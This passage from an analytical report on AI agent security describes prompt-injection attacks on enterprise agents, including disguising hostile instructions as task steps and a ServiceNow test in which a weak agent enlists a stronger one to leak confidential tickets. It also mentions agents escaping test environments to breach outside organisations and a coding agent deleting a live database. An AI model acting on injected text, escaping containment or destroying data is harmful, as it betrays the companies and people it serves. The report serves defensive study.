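| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | Flagship | 0% |

Companies might choose models from the weaker group to save money, for example on a service desk that handles thousands of routine requests a day. But these were attempts in a test environment, not break-ins, and several of the models are no longer current. Mellafe Zuvic, who works alone, also developed a tool that adds the missing check and so has some interest in the gap being important.

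The findings also don't directly apply to embedded agents. ServiceNow and Salesforce run their agents on their own software, which checks a user's or an agent's rights to particular records. The study applies more clearly to agents that a company builds with these frameworks and then connects to its business platform. Record permissions can still leave a similar gap, because an agent with permission to edit suppliers' records may be able to enter any bank account number, including an attacker's.

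The confused deputy is the easier of the two failures to prevent. When the rule is a fixed permission, as in the salary request, the platform can check whether the user has rights to the target and refuse if not, regardless of the model's output. Prevention is harder when permission depends on facts in several systems, as in DeputyBench, because somebody has to write each rule in a form that software can check.

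### Can vendors fix prompt injection?

One can reasonably argue that prompt injection is a bug. Microsoft patched EchoLeak, Salesforce patched ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, and Zenity reports that the chain of steps in SalesBleed no longer works. Models also differ enormously in how easily they follow hidden instructions, and one flagship model in the test that Mellafe Zuvic cites never did. If that difference comes from training, more training should help the others. Siu and colleagues' definition adds a theoretical reason for optimism because it separates the recipe from the malicious email. A system that could identify who wrote each instruction and what the user wanted could allow the recipe and block the email.

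The opposing view is that the weakness comes from how current models work. SQL injection, the conventional flaw it most resembles, can be reliably prevented by sending the database its commands and the user's data separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. A language model receives the developer's rules, the employee's question and the stranger's web form as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts, and training can teach a model to give some labels priority, but the model still has to interpret all the text.

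Siu and colleagues' solution depends on knowing which pieces of text caused an action. They acknowledge that this information "must be inferred from neural network execution" and that practical systems may only approximate it. Simpler filters look for suspicious phrases, but a filter that blocks any instruction to delete files also blocks an employee's request to delete old files.

The hardest cases are instructions that fit the user's task. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page includes an instruction to use a particular payment card. They count this as a breach because only the user should choose the card. But their formula for checking the source of instructions would allow it, since paying serves the user's task. The business equivalent would be an invoice with new bank details, given to an agent whose job is to pay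 invoices.

In tests, this kind of disguise appeared to work. Mistral-large attempted the forbidden action in 2.7% of trials when the malicious text made a crude demand, and in 45.9% when the text presented the same action as part of the task. For gemma-3-12b-it, the rate rose from zero to 57.1%. However, a Latin American model tested in Spanish attempted the action less often when the text was disguised, in 4% of trials instead of 24%. A model that resists one wording may still fail against another, so a score of zero on a single test is encouraging but doesn't guarantee safety.

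Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a hidden instruction works only 1% of the time and an attacker submits it in 100 sales leads, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. A failure rate that would be excellent for ordinary mistakes can therefore be too high when an attacker can fill in a public form as often as they like.

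Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Constantin traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

On balance, the second view fits the evidence better for the models in use in 2026. Vendors can fix particular attacks, and better models can make new ones less likely to work, but nobody in this debate has shown how to make a model reliably ignore hostile text while still following the outside instructions it needs. The weakness may not be permanent. A future design might keep instructions and data separate inside the model, or tests might show that a model holds up against attackers who rewrite their text after every failure. Until then, a company that lets an agent read public forms has to assume that some injected instructions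 will work, and the damage will depend on what the agent can reach.

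## How a compromise moves between connected systems

What an attacker can reach through an agent depends on the systems connected to it and the systems connected to those. In the earlier hypothetical example, an attack that began in the IT platform did most of its damage in the staff and finance systems.

### Systems as points, connectors as arrows

A diagram of the connected systems can show an agent's reach. Each system is a point, and each connector is an arrow from the system that stores the credential to the system that accepts it. The arrow's label lists what the credential permits, such as "read customer records". If the finance system stores a credential for reading tickets in the IT platform, an attacker in the finance system can read the tickets, but the credential doesn't give an attacker in the IT platform any access to the finance system. The agent's reach is everything an attacker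 can get to by following arrows from the agent, in any number of steps.

Suppose a company has an IT platform, customer records, email, staff records and a finance system. An outsider can make the IT platform's agent follow their instructions, perhaps through text in a support request, but can't see its replies. The company then adds connectors one at a time.

| Connector added | What its credential permits | What the attacker can newly do | Systems within reach |
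|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can read and edit IT tickets | Falsify tickets | 1 |
| IT platform → customer records | Read | Make the agent read customer data, but not receive the data | 2 |
| IT platform → email | Send messages to anyone | Receive tickets and customer data by email | 3 |
| IT platform → staff records | Read and edit employees' details | Receive staff data by email; change employees' bank details | 4 |
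| Staff records → finance | Copy bank details for payroll | Divert wages to another account | 5 |

One of the first two connectors lets the agent read customer records but not send them out, and the other lets it send email but not open customer records. Together they let an outsider steal the customer list, though someone reviewing each connector separately could reasonably approve both.

The number of such combinations grows faster than the number of connectors. If an agent can read r systems and send data out by s routes, r × s combinations could leak data. Once the company has connected staff records, the agent can read three systems and send data out by one route, which makes three combinations. A second route, such as a chat channel shared with suppliers, would make six.

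The last row involves a system the agent isn't connected to. The agent changes a bank account number in the staff records, and an ordinary payroll link passes the change to the finance system. Most companies would have set up that link long before they had an agent. Connecting the agent to staff records would then let it affect both systems, and the person who approved the connection might have thought about only one.

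A list of connectors doesn't show every path a compromise can take between systems. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) distinguishes an access graph, which records each permission by itself, from an attack graph, which also includes what someone could do with whatever that permission exposes. A developer's permission to read a code repository looks minor in an access graph. If the code contains a key to the company's cloud account, the attack graph also links the developer to that account. SpecterOps sells software that draws attack graphs, but the distinction is useful without it.

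Reach is an upper limit on how far a compromise can spread, because any step can fail. The model may ignore the instruction, or a person may refuse to confirm the action. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time and are independent, all three succeed about 51% of the time (0.8³).

An attacker can avoid some of these obstacles by stealing the credential that connects two systems and using it directly. This doesn't involve the model, so better training or stricter instructions wouldn't help. Attackers did this to hundreds of companies in August 2025.

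### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, sold by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used it to let website visitors contact the company. Customers could connect Drift to their Salesforce orgs, and Salesloft held the access tokens for those connections. An attacker who got into Salesloft's cloud therefore didn't need to break into each of these customers separately, which the graph shows as an arrow from Salesloft's cloud to each one.

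The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store code, from March through June 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they used it to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows, and that they also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service, and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

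According to CyberScoop, Salesloft's September statement didn't explain how the attackers got into its GitHub account or the AWS environment, or why the tokens were there. SpecterOps attributes the move from GitHub to AWS to keys stored with the code. That is plausible, but SpecterOps acknowledges filling gaps in the public account with "informed speculation".

Google's threat intelligence group and its security subsidiary Mandiant report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the attackers used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. The attackers queried support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities. The tokens were valid, and the theft didn't depend on a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform.

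As well as opening Salesforce, the attackers used tokens from another Drift integration on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could open only accounts that somebody had connected to Drift. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

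The attackers mainly wanted more credentials, according to Larsen and colleagues. They searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers sometimes paste in a password or key when asking for help. Each working credential would give the attackers a way into another system, perhaps at a company that had never used Drift.

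Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce org on 12 August and spent parts of the next two days learning what it contained and how the support system worked. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, which Cloudflare reconstructed from other logs.

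Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't learn that it was a victim until 23 August, six days after the theft. It then searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for its services, and replaced them all. It found no suspicious activity involving those tokens. The attackers hadn't taken attachments or compromised Cloudflare's own services. But on 9 August, before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce org, they had tried to use a Cloudflare token belonging to one of its customers. The attempt failed. Cloudflare doesn't know where the attackers got the token, but it may have come from another Drift customer's records.

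Estimates of the number of victims vary. In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, but only 22 companies had confirmed an impact by the September report. Later accounts tend to omit "potentially". For example, Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes the applications of more than 700 organisations as compromised.

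Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the attackers tried to use a token for Okta's Salesforce org, but the org rejected the connection because it came from an unapproved network address. Other companies may have escaped in the same way, so Cloudflare's figure of "hundreds" of affected organisations is safer than 700.

### What the Drift case shows about AI agents

The attackers used stolen tokens to query Salesforce directly with scripts, so they had no need to trick Drift's model, and none of these accounts describes anyone doing so. If an ordinary contact form had held the same tokens, stealing them would have exposed the same records. The case therefore provides no evidence about how often attackers manipulate agents or how well models resist manipulation. Drift also wasn't an embedded agent, since Salesforce didn't supply it.

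Other connected software has had the same problem. From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which sells software for managing relationships with existing customers. According to Okta, more than 200 organisations' tokens were at risk. The similarity suggests that the main danger is one supplier holding working credentials for many customers, whether or not its product uses a language model.

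But the Drift theft does show that when a company connects an agent, its records become only as secure as the place where the agent's supplier keeps the tokens. Permissions also matter. A chat tool might need to open a support case or look one up, but Drift's credential at Cloudflare was broad enough for a thief to export support cases in bulk. An agent that does more than chat usually needs access to more systems, so a thief who stole its credentials could get into more of them.

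### Klue, Context.ai and Vercel in 2026

The same kind of theft happened in June 2026 at Klue, which supplies sales teams with information about competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on 11 June an attacker used a stolen GitHub credential to plant code in the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems. The code collected customers' tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue shut down the affected parts of the service that morning.

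FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a warning to US brokerage firms from the body that oversees them, lists nine outside systems that Klue's product could connect to, including Salesforce, Slack, SharePoint and Google Drive. More than a dozen organisations, including several security companies, confirmed that the theft had affected them. The attackers took business contacts, support cases and business reports from Salesforce, then sent extortion emails. FINRA attributes the attack to a group called Icarus, while SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes it to ShinyHunters, along with the Drift and Gainsight thefts.

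Huntress, a security company and one of the victims, traced the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype integration. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue had abandoned the prototype but left the credential active, much as a dormant agent's permissions can remain active. However, the published accounts of the theft do not report that an AI agent was involved.

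An attack on Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, began at Context.ai, a small company that had released an office product in June 2025 with AI agents that could act in users' other applications. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai around February 2026. Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment in March but learned only in April that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

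One of those users was a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's Google settings appear to have let this single choice give broad access to the company's Google Workspace. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but the point is still important because Vercel had never been its customer, so a list of the software Vercel had bought wouldn't have included the product.

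According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted settings that some customers had stored for their applications. Vercel calls these settings "non-sensitive" because customers hadn't marked them as sensitive, but they could include passwords and keys. Vercel told customers to replace any such credentials.

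The attack crossed from Context.ai to Google and then to Vercel, and the stolen credentials could have given access to customers' own systems. The tokens existed so that AI agents could act for users, which makes this a better example of agent risk than Drift, but the attacker didn't have to manipulate an agent. The product was also separate from any business platform, so neither this attack nor the one on Klue went through an embedded agent's connector.

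### Agents that enlist other agents

A compromise can also spread from agent to agent within one platform. Costello, who found BodySnatcher, tested this on ServiceNow and published the results in November 2025. He used indirect prompt injection, which he calls "second-order", to make a weak agent recruit a stronger one.

According to AppOmni, the weakness came from three default settings. Both language models that customers could choose for conversations supported agent discovery, which lets one agent find others. Publishing an agent made it discoverable, and publishing several to the same chat channel put them in one team. An administrator could therefore connect agents without creating a workflow to link them, and often without realising it.

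Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and categorised IT tickets, and the other could read, create and update many kinds of records. He then played an employee who could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's, and submitted one containing instructions that the first agent had no tools to carry out. When the administrator asked that agent to deal with the ticket, the platform found the second agent, which copied confidential text from another ticket into the employee's own, where the employee could read it.

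ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user an administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address. All these attacks required tools that ran without human confirmation.

By default, both agents used the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation, so the second agent added tools but not necessarily permissions. The same agents could have done much less if an ordinary employee had started it.

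In the graph, each agent is a point, and discovery adds an arrow from each agent to every other agent it can enlist. If any agent in a team of n can enlist any other, there are n(n − 1) arrows. A team of ten agents has 90 arrows, while the same ten in five separate pairs have only 10. Adding an eleventh agent to the team creates 20 more, although the person who publishes it may see it as one new feature.

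ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that it intended this behaviour. That position has some merit, because discovery exists to let agents cooperate, customers can change the settings, and the agents stayed within the administrator's permissions.

The administrator hadn't asked either agent to copy a confidential ticket, and the person who benefited had no right to see it. The feature worked as designed and still let an outsider use text to direct a more powerful agent. ServiceNow's position is more convincing for customers who deliberately put agents in a team than for those whose agents were grouped by default.

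### Which links attackers have used

The table separates links that attackers have used from those that researchers have only demonstrated.

| Link | Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud → customers' tokens | Real attacks | Drift, Gainsight, Klue, Context.ai |
| Stolen token → customer's Salesforce org | Real attacks | Drift, Gainsight, Klue |
| Stolen token → employee's Google account | Real attacks | Drift, Context.ai |
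| Employee's Google account → employer's internal systems | Real attack | Vercel |
| Credential found in a stolen record → another system | Attackers searched for credentials; Cloudflare found no sign that they had used the 104 tokens | Drift |
| Outsider's text → agent → outside server | Demonstrations | EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, SalesBleed |
| Salesforce agent → company's Slack channels | Demonstration | SalesBleed |
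| Weak ServiceNow agent → stronger agent | Demonstration | Costello's November 2025 tests |
| ServiceNow → another company platform | Warning only | BodySnatcher |

In the real attacks, intruders stole credentials and used them directly, whereas the demonstrations depended on getting an agent to act. Efficiency is one likely reason for the difference. A single break-in at Salesloft produced tokens for hundreds of organisations, but an attacker using prompt injection has to plant text at each company and hope that the model follows it. A script using a stolen token is also more predictable than an agent.

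Attacks through agents may also be harder to notice, because a manipulated agent doesn't connect from an unfamiliar network address, as an attacker with a stolen token often does. The AI Agent Index, a public database of agents hosted by MIT, lists Costello's tests under known incidents for ServiceNow but labels them "risk research, not an incident report". The lack of confirmed attacks suggests that attackers rarely use this route, though some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

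## What to count, and what public records can show

Researchers' demonstrations and a few large thefts show what can go wrong when companies connect agents to their business platforms, but not how often it does. "How common are these flaws?" can also mean several things, and the correct answer for a single flaw can vary by a factor of 100 depending on which meaning is used.

### Platforms, deployments and agents

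Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a given kind of flaw at a given time. The population could be platforms, agents, or deployments, meaning each customer's own copy of a platform with its data and settings. In an invented example, four vendors have 10,000 customers in total. Each customer has one deployment, and together they run 200,000 agents. One vendor ships the same dangerously powerful example agent to all its customers. The table shows the prevalence if that vendor is the largest, with 5,000 customers, or the smallest, with 500.

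| Vendor that ships the agent | Platforms affected | Deployments affected | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 25% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Smallest | 25% | 5% | 0.25% |

An insurer that covers thousands of companies would want the share of deployments, while a security team deciding how many agents to review would want the share of agents. Deployments are usually the best unit for estimating harm, although counting them gives a global bank and a small charity equal weight.

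A count also depends on whether it covers flaws that exist, flaws that an attacker can reach, or flaws that someone has exploited. BodySnatcher existed wherever a company had the affected software, but an attacker could do much with it only where the new chat providers and a useful agent were active. ServiceNow knew of no exploitation. Published figures tend to cover either flaws that researchers have found or attacks that victims have noticed. The number of deployments where an attacker could reach a flaw is harder to get, because it depends on every customer's settings.

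The number of flaws present on one day also differs from the number that arise in a year. If conditions are stable, the two are related:

flaws present = flaws arising per year × average duration in years

Suppose 100 deployments together acquire ten new unsafe settings a year. About five are present on any given day if each lasts six months, and about 20 if each lasts two years, even though administrators make mistakes at the same rate. Dormant agents raise the number because nobody looks after their settings, so unsafe ones last longer.

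How long a vendor flaw existed is often unknown. BodySnatcher's CVE record lists the first affected version of the agent application but not when the flaw appeared. ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after Costello's report, but it could have existed for much longer. The year it is counted under also depends on the method, with the CVE number giving 2025 and the publication date giving 2026.

### Why customers of one vendor share their risks

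A misconfiguration usually affects one company at a time, but a flaw in a vendor's code can affect nearly all of the vendor's customers at once because they run the same code.

If a vendor has 1,000 customers, each with an independent 2% chance of having a dangerous setting, on average 20 customers will have it, and about 95% of the time the number will be between 11 and 29. If instead there is a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw in code that all the customers share, the average is still 20, but there is a 98% chance that no customer is affected and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are.

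Each customer faces the same 2% risk in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who depends on many customers at once, such as an insurer or a government whose departments all use the same platform. Prevalence is also harder to measure when the flaw comes from the vendor. A survey of all 1,000 customers on one day would find the flaw in either all of them or none, so it would provide very little evidence of how often vendors ship such flaws. Data from more vendors and more years would help, but there are few large vendors and their agents are only a few years old.

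Repairs also reach many customers at once. When ServiceNow updated most of its hosted instances on 30 October 2025, the share of customers exposed to BodySnatcher must have fallen sharply within a day. It didn't fall to zero, because some customers run the software themselves. The record, as reproduced by GCVE, also lists separate updates for hosted customers "with unique configurations", so ServiceNow's own cloud wasn't completely uniform.

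Unsafe defaults fall in between. Every customer starts with the same setting, and the affected share declines as administrators change it. Administrators who never change it are probably also slow to notice other problems, so a company that still has one unsafe default is likely to have several.

### What CVE records leave out

A CVE record is most useful to people who run the affected software and need to update it. If a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and the vendor may never publish a record. The CVE catalogue accepts records of flaws in cloud services, but vendors have different policies on submitting them.

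Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would publish records for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy that November. EchoLeak and SalesBleed were very similar attacks, which Microsoft and Salesforce respectively fixed in their own clouds. EchoLeak has a record, but the Japanese reporter 三村 looked for one for SalesBleed and found none. Ranking vendors by their number of records would therefore partly measure how willing they are to publish.

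ServiceNow publishes its own records. GCVE counted 13 over a 180-day period in 2026, and the ten flaws that ServiceNow disclosed from July to September probably account for most of them. The company has a practical reason to publish, because customers who run the software themselves have to install the fixes. In BodySnatcher's record, ServiceNow urges customers to update if they haven't already. A vendor with only cloud customers could have fixed the same flaw without telling the public.

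Salesforce also publishes some records, but the number depends partly on which problems count as vendor flaws and which as customer mistakes. In June 2025 AppOmni described more than 20 configuration risks in Salesforce's industry-specific products. Five received CVE records, and Salesforce left customers to deal with most of the others. Counting only CVE records would have missed about three-quarters of the problems in that batch.

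Product names create the opposite problem by making ordinary flaws look like AI flaws. For example, Security NEXT reported the SQL injection and file-upload flaws of August 2026 under "ServiceNow AI Platform", a name that covers the whole platform. The table shows how three simple searches would handle BodySnatcher and these two flaws.

| Search for records where... | BodySnatcher | SQL injection and upload flaws |
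|---|---|---|
| The description mentions the "AI Platform" | Found | Found, though neither is an AI flaw |
| The description mentions an agent | Missed | Not found |
| The affected products include agent software | Found | Not found |

The third search works best here, but it would miss an ordinary platform flaw that became much worse at companies with powerful agents. Like CVSS scores, the records leave out customers' agents and permissions, so researchers can't measure amplification by counting records, whatever search terms they use.

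CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws has the same gap, because it lists only flaws with a CVE number. CVE records are still good evidence that particular flaws existed in vendors' products and that somebody found them. If a vendor publishes CVE records consistently, their total is a minimum count of its flaws, but it is a poor basis for comparison with vendors that don't publish consistently.

### What vendors must report in Europe

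Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or about a month after the fuller notification for a severe incident. These duties also apply to products that were already on the market.

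The Act requires reports only of actively exploited vulnerabilities and of severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A flaw like BodySnatcher, which a researcher found and nobody is known to have exploited, would not qualify. An exposure like the one in June 2026, which ServiceNow attributed to researchers, might not qualify either.

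Many business platforms may also fall largely outside these rules. The Act applies to hardware and software that manufacturers place on the market, including any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to work. It covers a copy of ServiceNow on a customer's own servers, but generally not a service that people use only through a web browser. Cloud providers instead come under NIS2, an EU directive that requires them to report significant incidents but not every serious flaw. Phone apps complicate the distinction, because an app is a product and one could argue that the vendor's servers are remote processing the app needs.

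The reports could eventually show how often attackers exploit flaws in software that companies install. But manufacturers must send them only to the authorities and inform affected users, so the public won't see the reports themselves. ENISA must summarise trends every two years, so its first summary may not appear until September 2028. Even then, it will probably leave out unsafe settings chosen by customers, because the reporting duties concern manufacturers' products.

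### The Agent Incident Registry

CVE records describe flaws, but an agent can also do harm without any catalogued flaw. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of failures, attacks and demonstrations involving AI agents from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Its search covered 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, court documents and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records.

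Every record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a quotation that supports the event. The team set aside another 52 leads without this support. The team counts harm as realised only if a real person or organisation suffered the consequence. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, which counts as realised harm.

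The main group is the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, rather than being attacked or giving advice that a person followed. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This percentage does not measure how often agent flaws cause harm, as the breakdown by type of event shows.

| How the event became public | All records: harmful / total | Main group: harmful / total |
|---|---|---|
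| Attack or attempt in the wild | 92 / 110 | 44 / 56 |
| Failure with no attacker | 87 / 92 | 34 / 38 |
| Responsible disclosure to a vendor | 2 / 199 | 2 / 164 |
| Research demonstration | 3 / 86 | 1 / 78 |
| Total | 184 / 487 | 81 / 336 |

Only two of the 199 responsible disclosures involved realised harm, partly because researchers who report flaws responsibly try not to harm anyone. The 24% share in the main group therefore depends largely on how many flaws researchers report. If they had reported another 164 with the same outcomes, the share would have dropped to 17%, although agents would have been no safer.

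A single prolific researcher can have a large effect on the share of records that involve realised harm. The largest source in the main group, Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, accounts for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding the blog would raise the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%.

The same effect can create misleading differences between types of agent. In the main group, 8% of the records for assistants involved realised harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous systems. But most of the records for assistants came from responsible disclosures, while attacks and accidents made up more than half of those for autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if each group had the same mix of events, and got 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous systems.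 They don't consider the adjusted figures reliable either, because some groups contain only one or two attacks or accidents.

According to the paper, none of its counts estimates "incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". A prevalence estimate needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use, and the registry has none. The registry also has little information on agents that worked properly or safeguards that stopped an attack, because companies rarely publish such events. One record can cover a single victim or a whole campaign, so the number of records isn't the number of companies harmed.

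The registry has even less information on permissions. None of its 487 records identifies which tools the agent could use, and the sources give too little detail about the agent's authority to support any analysis. The registry therefore can't be used to test the main claim about amplification, that agents with wide permissions do more harm.

The labels also call for caution, because one person assigned them and the second person, who checked them, could see the first one's choices. The researchers disclose another reason for caution, which is that their employer sells security products for agents. Still, they made little attempt to turn the catalogue into an alarming statistic. Its most useful finding is about the kinds of failure. Accidents account for 34 of the 81 harmful cases in the main group, so studying only attacks would miss a large part of the harm.

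### ServiceNow's survey of security chiefs

A survey that ServiceNow published in October 2026 gives a very different picture. In the UK, 88% of firms had experienced an agent-related security incident in the past year, according to Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026). IT Finanzmagazin's *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (2026) puts the share in Germany at 92%. Jagran's *भारतीय कंपनियों पर मंडरा रहा नया खतरा* (2026) reports the same share for India, based on answers from 500 security chiefs.

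With a random sample of 500, sampling error would be only two or three percentage points either way. The bigger problem is which companies the respondents came from. In Germany, 54% of the companies ran between 100 and 999 agents and another 29% ran more than 1,000, so these are heavy users. According to official figures, only about half of large UK businesses use any AI, so the 88% can't plausibly describe all UK firms, or even all large ones, despite the headline.

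"Security incident" is also a broad term. Without a narrower definition, it could include the theft of a customer list, an agent deleting the wrong file, or an attack that a filter blocked. ServiceNow's security chief, Ben de Bont, used similarly broad examples to explain the danger. Kelly mentions OpenAI's admission in July that its agents had escaped from test environments and breached outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That incident was serious, but it didn't involve an agent embedded in a victim's business platform.

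The result is less surprising for companies with hundreds of agents. If a company has 500 agents, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of an incident during the year, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The German figure could therefore be accurate even if only one agent in 200 had an incident each year. This calculation is only an illustration, because agents at one company share software and settings. But it shows that a very high share of companies can have incidents even when a very low share of agents do.

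Even the figure for how quickly companies contained incidents is ambiguous. Kelly reports that 36% of those polled in the UK could contain them within 24 hours. IT Finanzmagazin gives 28% for Germany, but only of companies that had an incident. If Kelly's figure covers everyone polled, it corresponds to about 41% of the affected UK companies.

ServiceNow benefits from a high count of such flaws because it sells cybersecurity products. *ServiceNow Goes All-In on Cybersecurity* (Willing, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Bill McDermott, told investors in July that the company already had a "$1 billion-plus cybersecurity business". He called the risks that worry other chief executives a gap and ServiceNow the bridge. More than 500 customers were already using one of its products, AI Control Tower, which lists and manages a company's agents.

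The survey also rated companies on five criteria, including clear responsibility for agents, transparency and readiness for security audits. Only 13% of companies worldwide had a robust approach on these criteria. The criteria are sensible, but they mostly concern what customers should do, and ServiceNow sells software to help them do it. A company could have met all five and still been exposed to BodySnatcher, because that flaw was in ServiceNow's own code.

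The true number isn't necessarily lower, though, because companies may also miss incidents. Only 59% of the German security teams had a complete, current list of the agents in use, and a team can easily miss an incident involving an agent it doesn't know about. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, points to another reason companies could undercount. If a company can't reconstruct what an agent did, it may never learn that an outsider was directing it.

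If 92% of the survey's 500 companies had an incident, that would be 460 companies in a single year, yet the registry contains only 202 attacks and accidents worldwide since 2022. Companies undoubtedly keep many incidents private, and some registry records cover several victims. But a gap this large also suggests that many of the survey's incidents were too minor for anyone to report publicly. The survey is reasonable evidence that security chiefs at companies with many agents often see problems, though it provides almost no evidence of how many of those companies have a serious flaw.

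### Surveys with narrower questions

Surveys can get more useful answers by asking narrower questions. In March 2026, BCG, a consulting firm, surveyed 302 security chiefs about how often sensitive data had leaked to generative AI tools in the previous year. Respondents can more easily tell whether such a leak happened than whether they had an "agentic incident". But a count of these leaks would include an employee who pasted a contract into a chatbot and leave out an agent that changed somebody's bank details.

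Zenity surveyed 445 IT and security professionals and concluded that agents were exceeding their intended permissions "on a regular basis". This finding is closer to the cause of amplification, but exceeding "intended" permissions could mean two things. An agent might use a permission that an administrator granted without thinking, which is a misconfiguration, or get past a limit that should have stopped it, which is a software flaw. A survey that combines the two can't show which is more common.

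A survey question can be precise and still favor the survey's sponsor. *SailPoint warns of 40-to-1 gap in AI agent security* (Sugue, 2026) reports a SailPoint survey of 340 senior leaders, which found that 79% of companies ran agents in production but only 2% had identity security tools designed specifically for them. SailPoint sells identity security software and announced new tools of this kind along with the result. A company that controls its agents well with general-purpose tools would still count as part of the gap. Only about seven respondents make up the 2%, so even if the sample was random, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 20 to 1 and 80 to 1.

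Some sponsors publish more about their methods than others. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) gives the number of respondents (1,540) and countries (14), the respondents' roles and the survey dates. Darktrace, a security company, collected the answers in October and November 2025, so the results describe companies as they were about a year ago, despite the 2026 in the title.

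Of these surveys, Okta's comes closest to measuring how many organisations have a weakness that makes other flaws worse. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that 21% of organisations use shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions to govern their agents' access. Okta also sells identity software, but it asked about a specific practice that a company can check, and that practice is dangerous even if no one has exploited it.

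The 21% could be too low, because a security chief may not know that an employee has built an agent around a personal login. It could also exaggerate the danger, since some of those accounts may only be able to read harmless data. The figure can't be converted into a share of agents, because an organisation with one such agent counts the same as one with 500. It also doesn't show how many of these accounts an outsider could reach through a flaw in the platform.

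## Methods for estimating the flaws nobody has reported

Surveys can collect only what security chiefs already know about their companies' agents. To estimate how many flaws nobody has reported, researchers have to examine the systems themselves or infer the number from the flaws already found.

### Auditing a sample

The most direct method is to choose a sample of products or deployments, have experts look for flaws in each, and calculate the share that have one. The result is reliable if the sample resembles the whole population and the experts rarely miss a flaw.

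In 2025 IBM Research tested two proprietary AI agent products. The testers found ways to run their own code on the servers behind both, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026).

One product was an assistant for fixing software bugs. When a developer tags a bug report, the assistant reads it, examines the code and suggests a repair. Anyone who could file a report could hide instructions in it that only the model would see. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands could start others. The testers then reached storage that held copies of other projects' code.

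The other product was an AI service in which users build their own agents. Its flaw was that it didn't properly isolate the code it was designed to run. The code could contact any outside address, and data from one session could remain on the server, where another user might find it.

Two out of two is 100%, but a much lower true share could easily produce the same result. If a share p of all products have such a flaw, the chance that two randomly chosen products both have it is p². A 95% range allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower limit is the value of p for which p² = 0.025:

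p = √0.025 ≈ 16%

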